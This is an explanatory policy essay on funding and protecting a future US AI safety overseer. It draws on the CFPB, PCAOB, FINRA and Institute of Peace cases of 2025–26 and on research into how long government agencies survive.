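Appropriations give Congress the most detailed control. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) explains that lawmakers can use them to shrink an agency, move its money between tasks or forbid it to write a particular rule. A single yearly bill covers the Treasury and more than two dozen independent agencies, according to the Service's *Financial Services and General Government (FSGG) FY2026 Appropriations* (2026), so a dispute over one of them can delay funding for all of them.

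A lapse in federal funding could delay an AI overseer's rules even if the industry paid all the overseer's costs. The Treasury's plan would have the SEC supervise the overseer, and the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* notes that Congress sets the SEC's budget. When Congress failed to agree on spending in October 2025, the government shut down for 43 days and the SEC sent most of its staff home. Any AI rule that needed the SEC's approval would have been delayed.

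The Federal Reserve has the safest income. It earns interest on the bonds it holds, pays its own costs and normally sends the rest to the Treasury. It began losing money in fiscal year 2023 but kept paying its staff, because it can create money and record the shortfall as a claim on its future profits. An AI overseer could not do that. It could sell tests to developers, as Underwriters Laboratories does to manufacturers, but it would then have a reason to keep its customers happy.

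An endowment would protect the overseer from its donors, since they couldn't take the money back. If the overseer spent $120 million a year, it would need a $3 billion endowment at a 4% payout. The large laboratories could afford that together, but the public would know they had funded it.

### An agency whose director would not ask for money

Congress tried to protect the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders and other consumer financial firms. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve must transfer whatever the bureau's director considers "reasonably necessary", up to a yearly cap based on the Fed's 2009 expenses, and the appropriations committees have no say. A lenders' trade group argued that this violated the Constitution, which allows the government to spend money only under an appropriation made by law. In May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2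 for the bureau. Congress can therefore give a public AI overseer permanent funding if a statute names the source and the purpose.

But the Fed pays only when the director asks. In early 2018 an acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested no money for one quarter and spent the bureau's reserves. Congress left the rule unchanged. In February 2025 President Trump fired the director, Rohit Chopra, and soon put Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, in charge. Vought told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money because its reserves were "excessive". As with the removal of the Second Bank's deposits, one official could do this without a vote. The dates in the CFPB's *Funds transfer requests* show that the bureau then went about a year without new money. Its reserves fell from $350 million in April 2025 to $115 million in September.

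At the same time, Republicans in Congress tried to cut the cap through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes. The House voted to lower the 2025 cap from $823 million to $249 million and to take all but about $12 million of the reserves. The Senate Banking Committee's first draft set the cap at zero. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that a zero cap broke the limits on what a reconciliation bill can contain. Senators settled on a formula that produced a cap of $446 million, which became law on July 4, 2025. The parliamentarian may have saved the bureau, because Republicans were far short of the 60 votes they needed to close it by an ordinary bill.

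In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave Vought another reason not to ask the Fed for money. The law requires the Fed to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings", and the office read this to mean profit, which the Fed didn't have. Fortune (2025) reports that conservative lawyers had discussed this theory since the Fed began losing money, but no court had tested it. Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected it on December 30, writing that it "would be tantamount to closing what is left of the Bureau", according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). Ten days later Vought asked for $145 million.

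Two other judges have since agreed with Jackson. One ruled in California in March 2026, and the other in Oregon in September, in a case that 21 states and the District of Columbia brought. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Oregon judge found the attempt unconstitutional as well as unlawful. *State of New York v. Vought* (Farrell and Mustafa, 2026) notes that the Oregon case was still open in October.

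The courts required Vought to request funding but did not set the amount. Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) explains that the California order requires him to request the amount the director finds reasonably necessary. Seventeen days after that order, he requested $75.8 million for the next quarter, a little more than half of his previous request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vought Cuts Quarterly CFPB Funding Request by Almost Half* (2026).

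The employees' union had sued to stop mass layoffs. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let the administration immediately dismiss about two-thirds of the staff, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). The bureau had already shrunk from 1,758 employees in 2024 to 1,174 in March 2026. Shortly before he left in August, Vought told a House panel that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*.

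All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee support a bill to restore the CFPB's old funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). Their party will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill.

The bureau survived its first year under Vought largely because its reserves lasted until its defenders could win in court. But Vought also used those reserves as his first excuse for requesting no money. An AI statute should avoid both problems by requiring a set payment on a set date, without a request from anyone, and by prohibiting reductions based on the body's savings.

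### The audit board, public broadcasting and the Institute of Peace

Public companies and brokers pay most of the costs of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through a compulsory fee, so the board doesn't depend on appropriations. The SEC approves its budget. In May 2025 the House voted to close the board and give its work to the SEC, in the same bill that lowered the CFPB's cap. The Senate parliamentarian found that the provision closing the board also broke the reconciliation rules, and senators dropped it.

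The SEC could weaken the board without Congress. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left in July. The SEC later approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, about 9% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by roughly half. A smaller budget isn't necessarily an attack, and the board can probably still do most of its inspections. But compulsory fees do little to protect a body if a hostile supervisor decides how much it can spend.

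Congress had tried to protect the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to local radio and television stations, by approving its budget two years in advance. In June 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $1.1 billion it had already approved. Under a 1974 law, the Senate could agree by a simple majority. It did so 51 to 48, the House followed 216 to 213, and Trump signed the bill on July 24. Advance approval had given the corporation more warning than a yearly budget would, but had not made the money harder to cancel. The corporation began closing within days, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. NPR and PBS, the national networks, stayed on the air because they got most of their income from other sources.

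The United States Institute of Peace lost its Washington headquarters, which private donors had helped pay for. Congress created the institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation. In March 2025 Trump fired most of its board, and the remaining members, who held their seats because of their government jobs, replaced the institute's president. Members of Trump's cost-cutting team then entered the building with help from the police. The new leaders dismissed nearly all the employees and transferred the building to the government.

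In May 2025 Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the takeover was unlawful. The staff returned to the building for about five weeks, until an appeals court suspended her ruling. In December the State Department put Trump's name on the building.

An endowment could also be lost, since a president who can replace an AI overseer's directors can have the new ones sign the money over to the Treasury. Donors could guard against this by giving the money to a separate trust that pays the overseer only while it keeps testing models and publishing the results. Universities could choose the trustees.

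### When six companies pay the bill

FINRA charges its member firms according to their revenue, the number of brokers they employ and how much they trade. It also charges for services such as registration. It doesn't rely on fines to pay for its daily operations, because a regulator that did would have a reason to punish more firms whenever it was short of money. The SEC reviews changes to FINRA's fees but doesn't approve its budget, though it does approve the PCAOB's.

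FINRA can usually ignore one firm's threat to leave because it has so many other members. An AI overseer might have only six. If they split the $120 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million. If one left, the other five would each have to pay $24 million, or 20% more. With 3,000 equal payers, each would pay $40,000, and one departure would add about $13 to each remaining bill. In general, when one of *n* equal payers leaves, the others' bills rise by a fraction of 1/(*n* − 1).

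| Equal payers | Share of the budget each pays | Increase for the others if one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

If the remaining five refused to pay more, the overseer would lose $20 million, enough to employ about 20 strong engineers at Thomas's estimate of their cost. If they paid, a second company would have more reason to leave, and its departure would raise each remaining company's bill to $30 million. The three founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be even worse off, since one departure would raise the other two companies' costs by half.

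Charging by revenue would be fairer to small laboratories but would make the overseer more dependent on the largest one. If a company that paid 40% of the budget withdrew, everyone else's fees would have to rise by two-thirds.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, the fee-funded regulator that Congress abolished in 2010, had a similar weakness, because a savings bank that disliked it could switch to a different charter and regulator. A Senate investigation found that its largest payer, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. Examiners found hundreds of serious problems at Washington Mutual, but the office took little formal action before the bank failed in 2008. Its leaders also favored light regulation, so we can't blame the fees alone. But if six payers funded an AI overseer equally, each would supply about 17% of its budget, a larger share than Washington Mutual's.

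### Keeping industry money away from the standards

In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, published an article by three researchers who had been following the plans for a FINRA-style body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, list five matters that its designers have to settle:

- how it stays independent of the companies that fund it
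- how it handles findings that affect national security
- why the public and allied countries should accept its judgments
- how it gets guaranteed access to models and enough skilled testers
- how far anyone can trust its tests while the science is immature

They compare companies paying for their own evaluations to bond issuers paying the agencies that rate them, a practice that damaged public trust in the 2008 crisis. They think a majority of public members on the board may not be enough, because those members' interests can change over time.

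Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work by who pays for it. Only money from outside the industry would fund the standards that define a safe model. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the tests. This division is sensible because a company can gain much more by weakening a standard than by paying for a tool that its rivals and critics can inspect.

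Finding outside money is difficult. Congress could appropriate it but could later cut it off, as happened with federal money for public broadcasting. Private donors are an alternative, but two of the largest funders of AI safety research, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Writing standards is cheap compared with testing models, so a modest public grant might cover it.

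Nguyen and colleagues also want each company to sign a single multiyear agreement promising both money and access to its models, including those it uses only internally. A company could still break the agreement, but it couldn't quietly cut off testers while pointing to its payments as proof of good faith. They would also protect funding for tests of privacy and other public concerns. Those tests would probably be cut first when money is short, because companies have little commercial reason to pay for them.

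### Making the money harder to stop

A compulsory levy is the best answer to a company that threatens to leave. The statute should set the amount by a formula, such as a share of each company's average annual revenue from frontier models over the past three years. The average would keep a company from escaping the levy by delaying one release. A company that disputes its bill should have to pay first and sue afterward. Otherwise it could withhold money from the overseer during the lawsuit, even if it eventually lost.

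The levy would also be safer if more companies paid it. The PCAOB inspects auditors but collects most of its money from the companies they audit, so an angry audit firm can't withhold much. Congress could charge large businesses that buy access to frontier models, as well as the companies that build them. Having thousands of payers would reduce each laboratory's influence, but it would also give more businesses a reason to complain about the overseer, so the charge would have to be small.

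A reserve helps against threats that a levy can't stop, such as a long lawsuit or a hostile administration. The CFPB's $350 million reserve equaled about half its 2024 funding, and it lasted until early 2026 partly because Vought was spending less. An AI overseer should hold enough for two years, or $240 million in this example, since its lawsuits could take as long as Alpine's. Critics would call this hoarding, as they did at the CFPB. The overseer could answer them by publishing the target in advance and returning any excess to the companies that paid.

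A public share of the budget, perhaps a fifth, would make it harder to say that Google and OpenAI had bought their regulator, and would give members of Congress a reason to scrutinize the overseer. But the share should always be small enough that the overseer could stay open without it. If Congress withdrew $24 million a year from the overseer in this example, a full reserve would cover the loss for ten years.

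A supervising agency that approves the overseer's budget can stop it from spending too much or charging rivals unfairly. After *Consumers' Research*, the Constitution probably also requires some public control of compulsory fees. But an agency that wants the overseer to fail could use this power to cut off its money. Congress could reduce that danger by setting a minimum budget by statute, equal to the previous year's budget plus inflation, and letting the agency rule only on requests for more. The agency could still object to specific waste, but it couldn't use the budget to stop the testing.

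### Secure money and democratic control

An overseer with all these protections could ignore elected officials more easily, and some members of Congress have made this complaint about the CFPB since its first years. The Congressional Research Service explains that yearly appropriations give Congress and the president a regular chance to review an agency and change its priorities, and that independence generally makes agencies less accountable to them. If an AI overseer wasted money or harassed small laboratories, voters could reasonably expect Congress to act.

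Protecting an overseer against one official's refusal to pay would still leave Congress free to change the budget by law. Congress cut the CFPB's funding cap by 46% in 2025, even though the bureau's money came from the Fed. Members had to vote for the cut publicly, so voters could hold them responsible. Vought's refusal to ask for money had no such democratic support, since no law told him to close the bureau and three judges found that he had broken the law.

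The complaint that Congress rarely gets around to changing laws is harder to answer. A permanent levy, unlike yearly appropriations, doesn't force Congress to review the overseer's funding. Congress could schedule a vote on the levy every five years, with the old formula continuing if no new one passed. The overseer should also publish a budget detailed enough for outsiders to see what each test costs, and defend that budget at one of its regular hearings.

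Salaries will be the easiest part of that budget to attack. The PCAOB's chair earned about $673,000 before the recent cut, well above the president's $400,000, and the board's critics often mentioned that salary. An overseer that paid engineers $1 million each would give a populist a much better target. The overseer could defend those salaries by publishing what the laboratories offer for the same work, but that argument applies only to people the laboratories would hire to build models. The overseer's executives and governors should earn ordinary government pay.

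## What studies of agency survival show

Politicians attack government salaries every year, and most of the agencies paying those salaries stay open. Single cases can't show how often such attacks succeed, because people mostly remember institutions that closed dramatically or survived against the odds. Political scientists have therefore counted hundreds of agencies, including many forgotten ones. More than half of the federal agencies in the best-known count had ended by 1997, and the risk depended heavily on which party held power.

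### Are government organizations immortal?

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside the U.S. executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. He found that only 27 of the earlier group, about 15%, had disappeared, or roughly 0.3% a year.

But Kaufman compared only the agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973, so he missed every agency that began and ended between those years. He also left out independent agencies, and many of the bodies he counted did the basic work of government. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) quotes his admission that the selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity."

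In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) avoided this problem by following 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, each from its first year. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis's article gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* reports.

Lewis then compared the agencies that ended with others that had reached the same age and continued. This let him estimate how much each circumstance changed the risk.

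| Circumstance | Estimated effect on the yearly risk of ending |
|---|---|
| The president's party has changed since the agency's creation | 67% higher |
| One party holds both Congress and the presidency | About twice as high |
| A statute, not an executive action, created the agency | About half as high |
| Control has passed completely from one party to the other | More than three times as high |

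The last row describes an agency that one party created while it held both Congress and the presidency, and that now faces the other party in the same position. An AI overseer created in 2027 or 2028 could never be in that situation, because a Democratic Congress would have passed the law and a Republican president would have signed it. Whichever party later held both branches would have helped create the overseer. That party might still turn against it, but its leaders would have to explain why the party had changed its position.

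The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, closed in 1995 after Republicans won both chambers. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) reports that many Republicans resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care. An AI testing office that reported to Congress would be safer from presidents than a commission, but a new majority could close it just as easily, especially if it had expanded from testing into general advice about AI.

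### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. If the rate is constant at *h*, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 3% a year, the chance of lasting twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years (one agency-year is one agency existing for one year), in which 251 agencies ended, an average annual risk of 3.8%. The table compares that average with some invented patterns.

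| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 7 years | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% throughout | 81% | 54% |
| 3.8% throughout | 76% | 46% |
| 3%, but 10% in years 3 and 4 | 70% | 47% |
| 3%, but 8% in years 3 to 7 | 62% | 42% |

The third row approximates two years in which a hostile party controls everything and triples the risk. In the fourth row, five dangerous years reduce the chance of reaching year twenty from 54% to 42%. An agency that survives them has a 67% chance of lasting the remaining thirteen years, so early protection matters a lot.

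Real agencies can face an even more uneven risk of ending. Boin and colleagues studied 63 federal organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, 47 of which had ended by 2007. Their average risk of ending was about 2.5% a year. At a constant rate, about a quarter would have ended within twelve years, but 54% did, while many of the rest lasted for decades.

### When the danger is greatest

An older theory held that agencies are most vulnerable at birth and grow safer as they gain supporters. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians first need time to learn whether an agency is any good. In their model, an agency imposes losses on politicians when it fails at its job or defies their wishes. Politicians compare its record with what they would expect from an average agency:

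*S*(*t*) = *Z*(*t*) − *λt*

*Z*(*t*) is the agency's total losses by age *t*, and *λ* is an average agency's yearly loss. Politicians close the agency when *S*(*t*), the excess of its total losses over those of an average agency of the same age, passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency, because closing it is nearly irreversible and waiting may bring better information.

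Suppose the average loss is 2 points a year and the threshold is 12. An agency that causes a 30-point disaster in its first year has an excess of 28, so politicians close it. If the same disaster comes after ten quiet years, the excess is about 10, and the agency survives. An AI overseer that missed a serious danger in its second year would have little good work to offset the mistake.

The model predicts that the risk starts near zero, rises to a peak and then falls. Carpenter and Lewis tested this on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, after removing those designed to be temporary, and found the same general shape. The timing of the peak is much less certain. They put it at five years in one place and twelve in another, and in one of their tests they couldn't distinguish year two from year five. They also couldn't rule out that rising operating costs produce the pattern.

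Joseph Hoefer has proposed a law that would make an AI overseer expire after five years, which might force a vote when the risk of abolition is near its peak. That peak could also come sooner than usual, since Carpenter and Lewis expect politicians to judge an agency faster when its results are easy to see. Publishing every test would help outsiders check the overseer, but it would also give opponents material to use against it early on.

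Agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. This contradicts the common belief that politicians close agencies to save money. Closing an agency itself costs money, and another agency usually takes over its duties. A large deficit would do little to protect an overseer funded by industry fees, because closing it would cost the Treasury so little.

### Does insulation help?

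Congress can insulate an agency from the president by giving its leaders fixed terms, requiring members from both parties or placing it outside the departments. Lewis (2004) found in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that insulated agencies last longer. A new majority that can pass a law can also remove the insulation, but he argues that Congress has less reason to end an agency that presidents can't easily redirect, because it stays closer to what the typical member of Congress wants.

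That evidence comes from a period when removal protection generally worked. After *Slaughter*, a new AI commission would almost certainly lack that protection, so it would resemble the durable agencies in Lewis's data but be less independent.

Boin and colleagues found that among New Deal organizations, having a board raised the risk of termination for about the first six and a half years and lowered it afterward. Independence from other agencies also raised the risk at first, then lowered it after about five and a half years. This may be because a new independent body has no department to defend it and needs several years to find allies. If so, an AI overseer with a board would need outside help most in its early years.

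The same study gives only mixed support to the idea that agencies are closed mainly when their opponents win elections. Democrats created these organizations, and 83% of the closures happened under a Democratic president and Congress. Some had provided relief during the Depression and had little left to do once it ended. But Boin and colleagues estimate that the risk of closure was higher when Republicans controlled the House.

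Organizations created by law lasted 37 years on average, and those created by executive or departmental order lasted less than nine. But only eight of the 63 began with an order, and legal origin had no statistically significant effect after controlling for other differences. Lewis's larger sample is better evidence that a statute helps an agency survive, and it suggests that an AI overseer created by an order like the one Trump signed in June would be less likely to last than one created by statute.

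The estimates suggest that an expiry date raised an organization's yearly risk of ending by about 70%, but only 11 of the 63 organizations had one, too few to rule out chance. So the lack of a statistically significant effect is only weak evidence against the lesson of the First Bank. Boin and colleagues consider their conclusions robust because they have 1,854 yearly observations, but those include only 47 endings, so the estimates for boards and independence also warrant caution.

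### What the counts leave out

Politicians choose an agency's design for reasons that also affect its survival. Congress may insulate an agency because powerful members care about it, and those members may then defend it for years. With their support, the agency would outlast others even if the insulation had no effect. Comparing organizations from a single presidential term reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Roosevelt and Congress did not choose at random which organizations got boards and statutes.

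The studies also count some agencies as dead even though much of their work continued. Lewis counts an agency as ended if it lost its name, location and functions as a distinct organization, even if its staff moved elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Transportation Department took over its remaining duties. If an AI overseer merged into the Commerce Department and its examiners kept testing models, a similar study would count the overseer as dead, although the public might have lost very little.

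Studies can also make the opposite mistake, counting an agency as alive when budget cuts have made it ineffective. Carpenter and Lewis left out such cases, partly because they thought they were rare. That was reasonable in 2004 but looks much less safe after 2025, when, according to the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, President Trump was "unilaterally dismantling agencies." American University (2026) reports that the foreign aid agency USAID lost 92% of its staff, while the Department of Homeland Security lost 1%. The deepest cuts fell on agencies that seemed hostile to the president's agenda, which fits Lewis's finding about unfriendly presidents. But a study that counted only legal endings would have missed most of the damage, including the attempt to leave the consumer finance bureau without money.

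Few of the cases are public-private hybrids, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for an AI overseer. Lewis excluded "quasi-official" bodies such as the United States Institute of Peace. His data would also leave out a private regulator like FINRA, which is not a federal agency. The averages are therefore a fair starting point for a federal AI commission but only a loose guide for a private body that a federal agency supervises.

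### Reputation and built-in weakness

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) also offers an explanation of why some agencies can resist politicians. It compares three federal departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture became known for doing useful work well, and won support from groups that had little else in common, such as farmers, reformers and businesses. The Interior Department did not build a similar reputation. Politicians find it harder to attack an agency that several unconnected groups value, especially when those groups support different parties, because they can't as easily dismiss its supporters as a special interest.

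Carpenter was mainly explaining how agencies gain freedom of action, but the same support should help them survive. His theory predicts that an AI overseer would be fragile if only safety researchers and the leading laboratories respected it, and much safer if hospitals, security officials and state attorneys general also relied on its work. Nearly all of these groups would find accurate testing useful, even if they disagreed about what else they wanted, so the overseer should hire excellent testers before it takes on other tasks.

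Agencies find it hard to earn a reputation by preventing harm. The Food and Drug Administration, the subject of a later book by Carpenter, became famous because its examiner Frances Kelsey had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Americans could see what she had prevented because other countries had allowed the drug. An AI overseer that stopped a dangerous model everywhere would have no such comparison. It could instead publish flaws that its testers found and developers fixed, once the details were safe to release.

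Terry Moe, another political scientist, is more pessimistic. He argues in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that opponents who can't block a new agency will bargain for features that make it fail. Its supporters make matters worse by writing rigid rules, because they fear what the agency might do after they lose power. The workplace safety law of 1970 is the kind of compromise he had in mind. The Labor Department writes and enforces the rules, but a separate commission hears employers' appeals, and a research institute outside the department studies the dangers.

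An AI bill that needed Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature would give opponents plenty of chances to bargain. Moe's theory predicts that they would ask for voluntary membership, an early expiration date, a small budget and several layers of approval. Supporters might respond by writing specific tests into the statute, but those tests would soon be out of date. There are respectable arguments for most of the opponents' requests, so it would be hard to prove that anyone wanted the overseer to fail.

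Moe's theory is also consistent with the evidence on timing. If Congress created a weak overseer in 2027, its failures might become obvious by about 2032, and the people who had weakened it could cite them as a reason to close it. But Boin and colleagues found that some well-protected New Deal organizations died early, while others that looked vulnerable became lasting institutions. An agency that starts badly may therefore survive if it can still do something that people value.

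This suggests that supporters of an AI overseer could accept its having authority over fewer models at first, since Congress might expand that authority after several years of good work. They should not give up access to those models, the money to hire skilled testers or the right to publish results, because the overseer could not build a reputation without these.
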